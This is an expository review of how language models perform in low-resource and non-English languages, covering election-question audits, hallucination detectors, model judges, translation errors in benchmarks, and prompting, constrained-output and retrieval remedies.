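Spanish has an enormous amount of text, but probably much less about the election rules of Ohio or Minnesota. The models may therefore have had to carry facts from English sources into Spanish, which was difficult for models in earlier tests. They may also have searched less. Only a third of the responses that cited no source were complete, and fewer than one in ten of those in Spanish. In a separate set of 600 responses to misleading questions, one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with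 about 3% in English. If the same happened with the voter questions, part of the gap would come from the models not looking things up.

The percentages do not describe American elections in general, because de la Fuente and colleagues chose the ten states partly for rules that had recently changed or were in dispute. They asked each question only once and reached five of the models through developer interfaces, which may behave differently from the public apps. They entered Muse Spark's prompts by hand, so its results are not directly comparable with the others. The gap between languages is more reliable than any single score, because all six models did worse in Spanish. Analysts also rechecked over 300 responses with the largest differences between languages to see whether they had marked both languages fairly. The researchers expect similar gaps in other languages but did not test any.

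Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish*, an earlier test of older models, also found that most did worse in Spanish. The gaps were widest for Mixtral, Llama and Claude, while GPT-4 and Gemini did about equally well in both languages. Gemini's large drop in 2026 suggests that developers cannot assume the gap will stay closed, though the two tests used different questions.

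The 2026 study found a different result for misleading questions, which contained false or disputed claims about matters such as voting machines. The models rejected these claims in 91% of English responses and 89% of Spanish ones. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, had found much larger differences between languages when they audited ten chatbots in seven languages for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The chatbots repeated more false claims in Russian, Chinese and Spanish than in English, and their failure rates in Russian and Chinese exceeded 50%. Those rates include refusals to answer, so they overstate how often the chatbots said something false. The choice of claims may explain much of the remaining difference. The 2026 study mostly used well-known controversies that journalists had already debunked, and its models did worse on less specific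 claims, such as those about ballot harvesting, the collection of other people's ballots.

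## How far detectors, automatic judges and test sets can be trusted

In the study of election questions, human analysts made the final judgement on every response. Most researchers can't afford that, so they rely on a hallucination detector, a language model acting as a judge, or a translated test with fixed answers. Each of these can fail in low-resource languages, although detectors trained on labelled answers in Bengali worked almost as well as English ones on simple factual questions. Models asked to judge statements without such training missed more errors in South African languages than in English. Mistakes in translated tests can also make a gap between languages look much larger than it is.

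### How detectors work

Datta and colleagues compared three detection methods. One uses a classifier trained on a model's internal states, which may differ when the model is uncertain, even if its output sounds confident.

1. The model answers several thousand questions, and a program marks each answer as correct or hallucinated.
2. The researchers record numbers from the model's last layer as it produces the first token of each answer. These are either attention scores, which show how much weight the model gives to each earlier token, or activations, which are outputs from another part of the layer.
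3. They train a small neural network on 80% of the examples to predict the mark from these numbers, then test it on the other 20%.

This method needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial systems.

SelfCheckGPT needs only the model's answers. It assumes that a model repeats facts it knows more consistently than facts it invents.

1. The model answers once, always choosing the most probable token.
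2. It answers the same question 20 more times, this time choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities.
3. A program estimates from the 20 samples how probable each word of the original answer is. It averages the negative logarithms of these probabilities (NLL) and calculates a score of 1 − e^(−NLL).

For a one-word answer, the score is one minus the word's probability in the samples, so a higher score means the answer is more likely to be hallucinated. If "Mertzon" has a probability of 0.9, for example, the score is 0.1.

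Semantic entropy also uses repeated answers but compares their meanings, so "Mertzon" and "The capital is Mertzon" should count as the same answer.

1. LaBSE, a multilingual language model, converts each of the 20 answers into a vector.
2. Answers whose vectors have a similarity above 0.75 form a cluster.
3. The probability of a cluster, P(C), is the sum of the probabilities of its answers. The entropy is H = −Σ P(C) ln P(C).

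If all the answers fall into one cluster, the entropy is 0. If they form three clusters with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 1.03, which suggests that the model is unsure.

Both sampling methods miss an error that the model repeats every time. Semantic entropy also needs a model that can tell meanings apart in the language being tested. In the translation tests, XLM-RoBERTa could barely tell Fongbe texts apart. If LaBSE had the same weakness, all the answers would form one cluster, and the entropy would be 0 however much the answers differed.

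All three methods produce a score rather than a yes or no. Researchers usually evaluate such scores with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose three hallucinated answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct ones score 0.5 and 0.2. The hallucinated answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

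### Detectors in Bengali and other languages

In January 2026, Datta and colleagues published tests of these detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. They had GPT-4o-mini translate about 7,400 English questions asking for a place's capital, country or official language. They also used about 5,000 multiple-choice questions from Global-MMLU, which was not available in Urdu. They ran the detectors on Mistral 7B and 24B and Llama 8B and 70B.

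The table gives averages over the four models. The AUROC is for the classifier that reads activations, trained and tested in the same language.

| Questions | Accuracy, English → Bengali | AUROC, English → Bengali |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 77% → 28% | 0.79 → 0.74 |
| Countries | 78% → 28% | 0.84 → 0.82 |
| Official languages | 81% → 31% | 0.83 → 0.82 |
| Science and mathematics (multiple choice) | 61% → 42% | 0.80 → 0.66 |
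| Humanities (multiple choice) | 66% → 42% | 0.79 → 0.62 |

On the factual questions, accuracy was 62% to 64% lower in Bengali than in English in relative terms, while AUROC was only 1% to 6% lower. Results in Urdu were similar. The internal-state classifiers outperformed both sampling methods in every language.

On the multiple-choice questions, AUROC fell by 18% to 22%. These percentages understate the loss, because a detector that guesses at random already scores 0.5. In the humanities, the detector's lead over chance fell from 0.29 to 0.12, or by nearly 60%. The models' lead over random guessing, which would score 25%, fell from 41 points to 17, also by nearly 60%. The evidence that detectors decline less than the models they monitor therefore comes from the short factual answers.

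Datta and colleagues suggest that detection is easier than generation because a detector chooses between two outcomes, whereas a model generating text must choose each token from a large vocabulary. They found that Mistral 24B's token choices were much more uncertain in Urdu than in English, and that Bengali and Urdu text needed more tokens per byte and had lower accuracy. They think inefficient tokenization may be a key cause, but scarce training text confounds this correlation, as it did the earlier ones.

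Detectors trained only on English did much worse. With classifiers that read attention scores, AUROC on the Bengali factual questions was 25% to 30% below the English level, at about 0.56 to 0.62. Even in German it was 20% to 25% lower, so scarce text cannot be the whole explanation. Training on all five languages together narrowed the gap in Bengali to between 2% and 9%. On questions about capitals, this gave an AUROC of 0.71, the same as training on Bengali alone. A model's internal states apparently contain signs of uncertainty in each language, but a detector needs examples from that language to recognise them. Developers would therefore have to collect labelled answers in Fongbe before expecting similar results.

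A detector can have a similar AUROC across languages and still let through a larger share of wrong answers in some of them. Suppose a detector catches 75% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 25% of correct answers in both English and Bengali. At the accuracies on capitals in the table, about 9% of the English answers it passes would be wrong, compared with 46% of the Bengali ones, because the model answers wrongly far more often in Bengali.

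The accuracy figures also contain errors. A program counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. A person checked 50 of Llama 70B's answers for each language and type of question. In English, the program was right for 90% to 100% of the answers, but in Bengali it was right for only 82% of those about capitals and 78% of those about official languages. Outside English, most of its mistakes were correct answers marked wrong, often because a name has more than one spelling.

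Llama 70B's measured accuracy on capitals was 86% in English and about 37% in Bengali. If the program had wrongly rejected 18% of the Bengali answers, the true accuracy would be about 55%, so spelling is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The same labels were used to train and test the detectors, which may partly have learned to predict which names have several spellings.

### False statements in South African languages

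Ralethe and Buys found larger losses when they asked models to judge statements directly. They built *Multi-Hall-SA*, published in March 2026, from government web pages that exist in English and in isiZulu, isiXhosa, Sepedi or Sesotho. Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted facts that appeared in both versions, then made the same change to one detail in both. For example, it changed the deadline for claiming unemployment insurance from six months to two years. The test has 3,500 statements per language, half of them false.

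Four open-weight models with 8 to 12 billion parameters judged the statements zero-shot. In a second test, each model also received up to five relevant facts from a knowledge base. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Model | English | Average of the four languages | English, with facts | Average of the four, with facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.4 | 74.4 | 91.4 | 87.1 |
| Aya-101 | 78.2 | 69.9 | 83.7 | 79.4 |
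| T0++ | 76.2 | 63.5 | 82.2 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3 | 54.8 | 76.8 | 64.6 |

Ralethe and Buys report that models detected up to 23.6% fewer errors in the South African languages than in English. The gap was smallest in isiXhosa and largest in Sepedi. The models' main fault was accepting false statements. They missed 21.7% of the false statements they had caught in English, but flagged only 4.7% of the true statements they had accepted in English. Gemma's F1 fell by 6 points for wrong numbers and by 16 for wrong organisations or people, perhaps because digits look the same in all these languages.

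Supplying facts helped most in the South African languages. Ralethe and Buys say it cut the gap with English by 59.4% on average, but the F1 scores in the table imply that the gap fell by about half, from 12.6 points to 6.4. They call the result an upper bound because a real search system would sometimes find the wrong facts or none.

These results are compatible with the small losses in Bengali because the tasks are very different. The internal-state detector learned from thousands of labelled Bengali answers to predict whether the model's own answer was right. It only had to detect signs of uncertainty in the model, so it didn't need facts such as the capital of Irion County. A model judging a Sepedi statement had no labelled examples, and it needed both a command of Sepedi and facts such as which government department issues identity documents.

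The two studies also use different measures. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while F1 depends on the cutoff between true and false. If a model's cutoff shifted so that it labelled fewer Sepedi statements false, its F1 would fall even if it still gave the false statements lower probabilities than the true ones. The studies tested different languages and models too, so they cannot show how much of the contrast comes from the method.

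### False alarms and step-by-step reasoning in Bengali

A detector that flags everything catches every hallucination, so a fair test must also include correct answers. *BenHalluEval* (Adib, Sani and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models this way in Bengali. GPT-5.4 wrote 12,000 false answers, summaries and mathematical solutions, and the researchers added 4,000 correct examples. The models received each item with its source text or problem and classified it as hallucinated or not.

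The researchers' overall score is the average of the false-positive and false-negative rates:

BenHalluScore = (FPR + FNR) / 2

Lower scores are better. A model that always answers yes has a false-positive rate (FPR) of 100% and a false-negative rate (FNR) of 0%, so it scores 50%. A model that always answers no also scores 50%. The table gives the FPR followed by the FNR.

| Model | Question answering | Summaries | Mathematics |
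|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 14% / 17% | 8% / 11% | 32% / 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 48% / 29% | 18% / 7% | 20% / 16% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28% / 66% | 5% / 11% | 25% / 29% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 16% / 79% | 4% / 31% | 6% / 73% |
| TigerLLM 9B | 18% / 38% | 5% / 48% | 21% / 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% / 82% | 32% / 26% | 17% / 89% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 88% / 20% | 71% / 10% | 2% / 97% |

Mistral Nemo would have come second in question answering if the test had contained only false answers, but it also flagged 88% of the correct answers. In mathematics, it accepted nearly everything. TigerLLM, a Bengali model, had the second-best overall score in question answering but the worst in mathematics, so training for a particular language did not help equally on every task.

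Three models did much better when the questions mixed Bengali and English in Latin letters. Adib and colleagues suggest that Latin script helps the models draw on their stronger English. But they also report that the false answers in this version were in Latin letters while the correct ones stayed in Bengali script, so the models may have used the script to tell them apart.

The researchers also asked Llama and Mistral Nemo to reason step by step before judging. In question answering, Llama's false-negative rate fell from about 80% to 13%, but its false-positive rate rose from 14% to 83%, because it had largely switched from accepting answers to rejecting them. Its overall score also worsened for summaries and improved by only about one point in mathematics.

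With step-by-step reasoning, Mistral Nemo's false-positive rate for summaries fell from 70.5% to 45.4%, while its false-negative rate rose only from 9.9% to 14.1%. The paper dismisses this gain on the grounds that false positives rose above 90%, but its own table shows the improvement. Step-by-step reasoning helped in this one case but did not reliably help the two small models tested. The test also used artificial errors, which may be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make on their own.

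### Model judges and native speakers

Many studies use a large commercial model to score other models' output. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers that did this in multilingual or low-resource settings. Twenty-six used a GPT model as a judge, and 15 relied on a single model family. Eight did not report checking the judge, including three that scored output in low-resource languages. Others checked the judge only in English. One of these built a judge for five languages but compared it with human ratings only in English.

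Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether judges give the same verdict on the same content in different languages. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, reference answers that were supposed to be correct, with parallel versions in up to 20 languages per task. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the observed rate of agreement, and Pₑ is the rate expected by chance. Fu and Liu report an average kappa of about 0.3, with lower consistency in low-resource languages, and conclude that models are not yet reliable multilingual judges.

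A low kappa can be misleading here, because if a judge accepts nearly every answer, its verdicts in different languages will usually agree by chance. On one reading test, GPT-3.5 accepted 97.7% of the answers and had a kappa of only 0.14, which implies that its verdicts in any two languages agreed about 96% of the time. Rejecting correct answers is a clearer sign that a judge is unreliable. On mathematics questions, GPT-4o rejected 15% of the reference answers, and Aya Expanse, a model trained for multilingual use, rejected 44%.

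Consistency also doesn't show whether a judge agrees with people. Four studies from 2026 compared the two directly, with mixed results:

- Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. *Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) found moderate correlations between model judges and native speakers on grammar (0.46) and coherence (0.33). On the correctness of the Bashkir, the correlation was only 0.16 and not statistically significant. The judges rated a GPT-2 model above the much newer YandexGPT-5-Lite, while native speakers preferred YandexGPT.
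- Ten African languages. In *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026), native speakers usually gave language lessons higher scores than GPT-5.2 did. The differences were larger in Yoruba and Zulu.
- Akan and Amharic. *WAXAL* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with native speakers on whether 99 outputs kept the meaning of a reference text. The correlation was 0.71, and Gemini's scores were on average only 0.03 higher on a scale of 0 to 1.
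- Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian. *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation* (2026) found that judges' scores diverged from those of Estonian speakers, and that their rankings of models for coherence changed between the three languages.

The task may largely explain the good result for Akan and Amharic, because comparing an output with a reference requires less knowledge of natural usage than judging whether a Bashkir sentence is correct. But the judge was also a recent, capable model, so it is hard to say whether the task or the model mattered more.

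Automatic judges can also be too strict or too lenient. GPT-5.2 was stricter than native speakers of the African languages, but the review of 33 papers cites evidence that GPT-4 tended to give higher scores when people disagreed, especially in lower-resource languages. No single correction would therefore work for every judge. The Estonian annotators themselves agreed only moderately with one another (kappas of 0.39 for coherence and 0.32 for fluency), so even a good judge could not match all of them.

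### Errors in translated tests

A test with fixed answers doesn't need a judge, but its questions may be wrong. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) re-examined MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators had put into ten languages. The German translation of one problem changed the number of girls who were not in the Girl Scouts to the number who were.

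The scoring program caused other errors. It read numbers by English conventions, although 2,000 can appear as 2.000 in French, and it often failed to recognise Bengali numerals. The researchers at Google corrected the questions and the program, then scored the models again.

| Model and language | Original score | New scoring program only | Corrected questions and program |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, English | 97.6% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
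| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5, Swahili | 95.2% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, English | 98.4% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, Swahili | 75.6% | 76.8% | 81.2% |

On the corrected test, the difference between the best and worst language shrank to 2 points or less for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Smaller models still had gaps. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, scored 99.6% in English, 18 points more than in Swahili.

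The gains from the new scoring program are convincing because the models' answers hadn't changed, but the gains from the corrected questions are harder to interpret. Peter and colleagues had Gemini retranslate questions that most strong models had failed. If models still failed, they tried again or reworded the original. This procedure finds many real errors, but it could also make a question easier when the question was sound and the models were wrong. Scores close to 100% are partly a result of this procedure.

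Fu and Liu measured the consistency of judges on the uncorrected version of the same mathematics test. If a mistranslated question no longer matched its reference answer, a judge that rejected the answer would have been right, but the study would have counted this as an error.

Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, estimated the effect of translation errors without changing the questions. They had four language models mark errors in machine-translated tests in European languages, then compared the accuracy of eight other models on questions with and without errors. After they controlled for language, type of test and whether a model had solved the English original, accuracy was 6 to 8 points lower on questions with errors. GPT-5.2 found at least one error in 63% of cases, which implies an overall loss of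 about 4.3 points.

Correcting for these errors left the models' ranking almost unchanged, because every model lost a similar amount. Comparisons between languages are less reliable, since models will appear less capable in languages with worse translations.

The estimate depends on how well models can find translation errors. Thellmann and colleagues compared the passages GPT-5.2 marked as errors with those professional translators marked and found an F1 of 0.55, ranging from 0.34 to 0.78 across languages. The other three models scored between 0.13 and 0.23. Some disagreements were only about where an error began or ended. A check with a separate translation-quality tool also showed lower accuracy on questions with errors, which makes the result more credible.

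Translation can also make a question easier. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes how a program can reveal the answer by translating a question and its answer options separately. If the question ends in a feminine article and only one option is a feminine noun, a model can choose correctly from the grammar alone. The paper also documents systematic errors in Global-MMLU, the source of the multiple-choice questions used by Datta and colleagues and for the recent Claude scores. A gap of one or two points on that test could therefore come from the translation.

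Writing test questions in the target language avoids translation errors but not other mistakes. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) audited IndicIFEval, which tests how well models follow instructions in Indian languages, and flagged substantially more problems in the part written directly in those languages than in the translated part. In some cases, the scoring program checked a different requirement from the one in the prompt, so a model could follow the prompt and still fail.

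## Experiments with prompts, translation, constrained output and retrieval

Most organisations that use a language model cannot retrain it, but they can change its input and how they use its output. Translating the input into English has the best experimental support of these remedies, at least for languages that translation systems handle well. It works badly when the answer must be an exact phrase from the original text, and it can turn a question about one person into a question about another. Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning improve some models' results and worsen others'. Restricting a model to permitted labels ensures that it answers with one of them, but the answer can still be wrong. Supplying documents helps only if the system finds the right ones. Letting a model decline to answer tends to leave speakers of low-resource languages with fewer answers.

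### Translating requests into English

The usual procedure has three steps:

1. A translation system, or the model itself, translates the question into English.
2. The model answers in English.
3. The system translates the answer back into the user's language.

Classification doesn't need the last step, because the labels stay the same. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, tested this shorter version on three hosted models that choose among fixed options and return a probability for each. Native speakers wrote 640 requests in each of Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Yoruba and Zulu. GPT-5.4 mini translated the requests into English, and the models then had to identify what the user wanted. The table gives average accuracy.

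| Model | Original request | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna (OpenAI) | 84% | 89% |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | 70% | 92% |
| Perplexity Decider | 81% | 91% |

Translating the requests into English removed about a third of gpt-6-luna's errors and nearly three-quarters of Microsoft's. This is good evidence because the requests had not been translated from English. Many test sets have been, and translating them back may recover the original wording. A second test by Yao and colleagues covered 51 languages and used text translated from English. When it was translated back, 18.4% of the translations matched the original apart from case, punctuation and spacing. Average accuracy in the 50 languages other than English rose by 2 to 5 points.

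The result of translating a question into English first depends on the translator. In *AfriqueLLM* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B's translations into English had chrF++ scores of 56.9 for Swahili and 45.8 for Hausa, but only 29.8 for Yoruba, 21.9 for Ewe (a relative of Fongbe) and 20.7 for Tigrinya. A small model that translates its own input would therefore often start from a badly garbled version of an Ewe question. Larger models have trouble too. *Nsanku* (2026) tested 19 models on 43 Ghanaian languages and found that none scored both highly and consistently across languages. Its sentences came from the Bible, which models have probably seen in many languages, so everyday requests could be harder to translate.

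A language model asked to translate a question may also do something else, such as answer it. *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) had 13 models translate English questions into Korean. Annotators found 308 cases of this error and 266 cases with a wrong name. The questions were full of difficult names, so ordinary text would produce fewer wrong names.

### How a wrong name leads to a confident wrong answer

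*TransQuest at WMT2020* (2020) records a translation from Sinhala in which the name Shividru became Shiv. Suppose that a Sinhala speaker asks a chatbot who Shividru is, and the translator makes the same mistake:

1. The English question reads "Who is Shiv?"
2. Shiv is a common form of Shiva, the Hindu god. The model describes Shiva accurately.
3. The translator puts the description into fluent Sinhala.

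The user gets a confident answer about the wrong figure, although the model answered the English question correctly. A detector that looks for signs of uncertainty would probably miss the error, since the model has learned a great deal about Shiva. The model might also have failed to answer the original Sinhala question, but that prompt would at least have contained the right name.

Copying names unchanged would prevent this error but cause others. *Towards Cross-Cultural Machine Translation with Retrieval-Augmented Generation from Multilingual Knowledge Graphs* (2024) gives the example of *The Catcher in the Rye*, whose Italian title is *Il Giovane Holden*. An English reader would find the book harder to recognise from the Italian title or its literal translation, "The Young Holden". A translator needs a record that the two titles belong to the same book, and such records are likely to be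 scarcer for local people and works in small languages.

### When asking directly works better

Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (*Beyond English*, 2025) split each prompt into the instruction, the text, any worked examples and the requested output. Each part could be in English or the original language, which gave up to 24 combinations. They tested 35 languages, mainly on GPT-3.5 Turbo, translating with Google Translate. The scores below run from 0 to 1. Those for direct and fully translated prompts are calculated from the best score and the percentage gains in the paper.

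| Task and language | Everything in the original language | Everything in English | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, Swahili | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Inference, Urdu | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Finding names, Hausa | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Finding names, Ewe | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Finding an answer in a passage, Bengali | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.68 |
| Finding an answer in a passage, Malayalam | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.49 |

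Full translation helped with inference but gave much worse results when the task was to find an answer in a Bengali or Malayalam passage. That task requires the model to copy a phrase from the passage, and translating the passage into English and the answer back can change the wording even when the meaning stays the same. Some of the loss is therefore probably due to scoring, but a user who needs the exact words of a contract or a medical leaflet would have the same problem. Keeping the passage in its original language gave better results in every language tested on this task.

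The last column overstates what a user can expect, because Mondshine and colleagues picked the best combination after seeing the scores. The comparison between direct and fully translated prompts doesn't have this problem, but the model is now old.

The subject of the question matters as well. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, compared about 80 models on two kinds of multiple-choice question in 13 languages. The general questions required no local knowledge. The local ones, mostly from regional exams, concerned the culture of the language's speakers. Because the two sets differed in difficulty, the researchers estimated a difficulty *b* for each question and an ability *θ* for each model, in each language and on each kind of question:

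P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The gap between languages is a model's ability in the local language minus its ability in English. In Telugu and Nepali, the two languages with the least data, the gap averaged −1.22 on general questions and −0.27 on local ones. The table expresses these gaps as percentages by showing how often a typical model would answer a question correctly in the local language if it answered the same question correctly 80% of the time in English.

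| Languages | General questions | Local questions |
|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | 54% | 75% |
| Bengali, Greek | 61% | 76% |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | 65% | 79% |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | 70% | 83% |

Models answered general questions much better in English in every group. For local questions, the advantage of English was small in Telugu and Nepali and disappeared in the best-resourced group. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually answered local questions better in the local language. Native speakers had discarded poor English translations, so the English results would probably be worse with a real translation system.

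Zhang and colleagues subtract the gap on general questions from the gap on local ones and find a positive result for 98% of model-language pairs. They conclude that models can access cultural knowledge more easily through the local language, although weak command of that language often hides the advantage. Translation could also explain the result. The general questions were translated from English into the local languages, and the local questions were translated in the other direction. If translation makes questions slightly harder, each kind would be easier in its original language, and the result would be positive even if models could access the knowledge equally well in both languages.

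*PerCul* (2025) examined Persian cultural questions that a model answered correctly in Persian but wrongly in English. In 27% of cases the translation had failed because English lacked an equivalent. For example, Persian has separate words for bowls that hold powdered sugar, sugar cubes and crystal sugar, and all of them became "sugar bowl". In another 19% the translation was correct but lost a nuance. The remaining 54% had accurate translations, which supports the idea that the language itself affects what a model can recall. Some of those cases could be due to chance, since an inconsistent model will sometimes be right in one language and wrong in another.

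For someone building a service, the pattern matters more than its cause. Translating general questions into English is a sensible default if the language has a good translation system. Questions about local customs, names or institutions need to be tested directly in the local language.

### Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

Trivedi and colleagues repeated their 99 Burmese questions about mpox with one worked example, with three, and with three plus an instruction to reason step by step. The table shows the share of answers that an automatic classifier labelled as contradicting the reference.

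| Model | No examples | One | Three | Three, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.2% | 13.1% | 7.6% | 6.2% |
| Llama 70B | 8.1% | 5.6% | 17.1% | 9.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 11.4% | 9.2% | 8.3% | 5.0% |
| SeaLLM 1.5B | 5.1% | 6.1% | 9.1% | 5.1% |

Three examples in the prompt cut the smaller Llama's rate by more than half but doubled the larger one's. The researchers could not explain the increase. Each answer changes a rate by about one percentage point, so most of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

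Fewer contradictions do not necessarily mean better answers. With step-by-step reasoning, the average similarity in meaning between answers and references fell from 0.63 to 0.54 for Llama 8B and from 0.61 to 0.52 for Gemini. The models may have given vaguer answers, which contradict less. Changing the prompt made hardly any difference in the Armenian test, which had short factual answers.

Translation experiments also had mixed results. *Can Linguistically Related Languages Guide LLM Translation in Low-Resource Settings?* (2026) found several cases in which quality fell as the number of examples rose. *Compensating for Data with Reasoning* (2025) tested Gherdëina, a variety of Ladin from northern Italy. Elaborate prompts helped most models little or not at all, particularly when translating into Italian, and a plain instruction sometimes worked best. One method that supplied translated fragments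 helped significantly, but only for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Mitra and Agrawal (2026) report a larger gain in *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability*. They gave two small models multiple-choice reading questions in the original language, in English, or in both. In another version, the model reasoned in the original language and again in English, then reconciled the two. The table gives average accuracy in Urdu and Yoruba.

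| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Original language | 44.6% | 46.0% |
| English | 44.3% | 85.4% |
| Both | 44.3% | 81.7% |
| Both, with reasoning in each | 69.7% | 83.6% |

The paper emphasises gains of 25 and 38 points over the original-language prompt. For Qwen, however, the English text alone produced the whole gain, and the longer reasoning procedure scored slightly lower than English alone. Qwen also did worse with both languages than with English only, which the researchers call bilingual interference. In Bengali, Afrikaans and Swahili, Qwen's accuracy was 63.0% with the reasoning procedure, 66.3% with the original language and 86.6% with English.

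Llama benefited from reasoning in Urdu and Yoruba, but its results with English text are puzzling. It scored 82% when English replaced well-resourced languages and 44% when it replaced Urdu and Yoruba, although complete English versions of the questions should be the same in both cases. The averages may include prompts that were only partly in English. The English text came from the test set rather than a translation system, so both models would probably gain less in practice.

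These results don't support step-by-step prompts as a general remedy, and neither does the earlier Bengali test, in which reasoning mostly made a small model reject more answers. Such prompts are easy to try, but developers need to test them with each combination of model and language.

Another simple option is to instruct the model to say when it doesn't know the answer. Models seldom do this unprompted. When Trivedi and colleagues asked 50 Armenian questions without a passage, human checkers counted one admission of ignorance from Llama, one from Gemini and seven from HyGPT. But an instruction can help only if the model can tell what it doesn't know. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) asked models to state their confidence as a number between 0 and 1. The numbers were meaningful in well-resourced languages, but in low-resource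 ones the multilingual model Aya-13B gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

### Restricting answers to the permitted labels

Software can prevent out-of-label output by blocking every token that does not belong to a permitted label. It can also let the model write freely, check the result, and prompt the model again if the check fails.

Suppose a model reads a Lingala post about soldiers burning houses and must answer "violation", "no violation" or "unclear". The right label is "violation". For simplicity, treat each label as one token, and suppose the model gives these probabilities:

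| Next token | Before blocking | After blocking |
|---|---|---|
| violation | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| no violation | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| unclear | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| anything else | 0.65 | 0 |

Blocking removes the 0.65 and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.35. If the program then takes the most probable token, it always gets a valid label, but here the label is wrong. The restriction has not changed the order of the three labels, but it has made "no violation" look more certain, since its probability rose from 0.20 to 0.57 without any new evidence.

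If the model samples a fresh answer each time, retrying gives the same mixture of labels, but there is still a 27% chance (0.65³) of having no valid label after three attempts. If the model always picks its most probable token, it will repeat the same invalid answer until the prompt changes. A check can also miss faults, such as the extra explanations that Vajjala and Shimangaud still found after adding their control tool. Retrying does have one advantage over blocking, because the developer sees the repeated failures and can tell that the model has not understood the task.

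The experiments confirm that valid labels can often be wrong. Mitra and Agrawal scored only the permitted options because early trials had produced blank and malformed answers. Accuracy on untranslated Urdu and Yoruba text was still about 45%. Their paper also shows some blank answers, so the restriction may not have applied everywhere. Yao and colleagues found the same weakness in a newer system, gpt-6-luna. On natural language inference, 29% of the Urdu answers to which it gave a probability of at least 0.9 were wrong.

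Restricting output is still worthwhile because it removes a fault that can distort comparisons between languages and break other software, but it does not affect whether the model understood the text.

### Finding and using documents

Retrieval-augmented generation gives a model relevant documents along with the question. A typical system works as follows:

1. In advance, a program divides the documents into passages and converts each passage into a vector that represents its meaning.
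2. When a question arrives, the program converts it in the same way and selects the passages with the most similar vectors.
3. A second model, called a reranker, compares these passages with the question more closely and puts the best ones first.
4. The language model receives the top passages and the question, and writes an answer.

A failure at any stage can spoil the result. *The Cross-Lingual Cost* (2025) measured the stages separately for questions and documents in Arabic and English. It found that the final accuracy almost equalled a simple product:

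share correct = share found × share ranked well once found × share answered correctly once ranked well

If the three shares were 0.80, 0.90 and 0.90, the system would answer 65% of questions correctly. If the share found fell to 0.70, accuracy would fall to 57%, and a better language model could do little to raise it. The product of the three shares closely matched the results on legal questions, which models could rarely answer from memory.

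When the question and the document were in different languages, the main problem was finding the document. For one of the retrieval models, the resulting gap was 12% on legal questions and 9% on travel questions, larger than the gap in writing the answer. Arabic and English both have plenty of text, but a language such as Fongbe has so little that a useful document will usually be in French or English, so this mismatch would affect most questions.

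Vector-based search is also weaker outside well-resourced languages. *Where Does Retrieval Fail?* (2026), which introduces a test for agricultural advice, attributes this partly to tokenizers that split words into many fragments and partly to a bias towards certain languages. A search system that represented Fongbe texts as poorly as XLM-RoBERTa did in the translation tests could not distinguish passages on different topics, such as maize and malaria.

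Translating the question before the search can help, but the translation may get names wrong. *Amharic-English Cross-Language Question Answering Using Statistical Machine Translation* (2026) describes an older system in which a mistranslated name could make the search fail before the program looked for an answer. If the Sinhala question about Shividru went through such a system, it would probably retrieve pages about Shiva, giving the model documents that support its mistake.

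A capable model seems to have less trouble reading a document in another language. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered nearly all of Goldman and colleagues' cross-lingual questions when given the original article, though that test used reasonably well-resourced languages and always supplied the right article. Supplying the facts also narrowed the gap with English in the South African tests.

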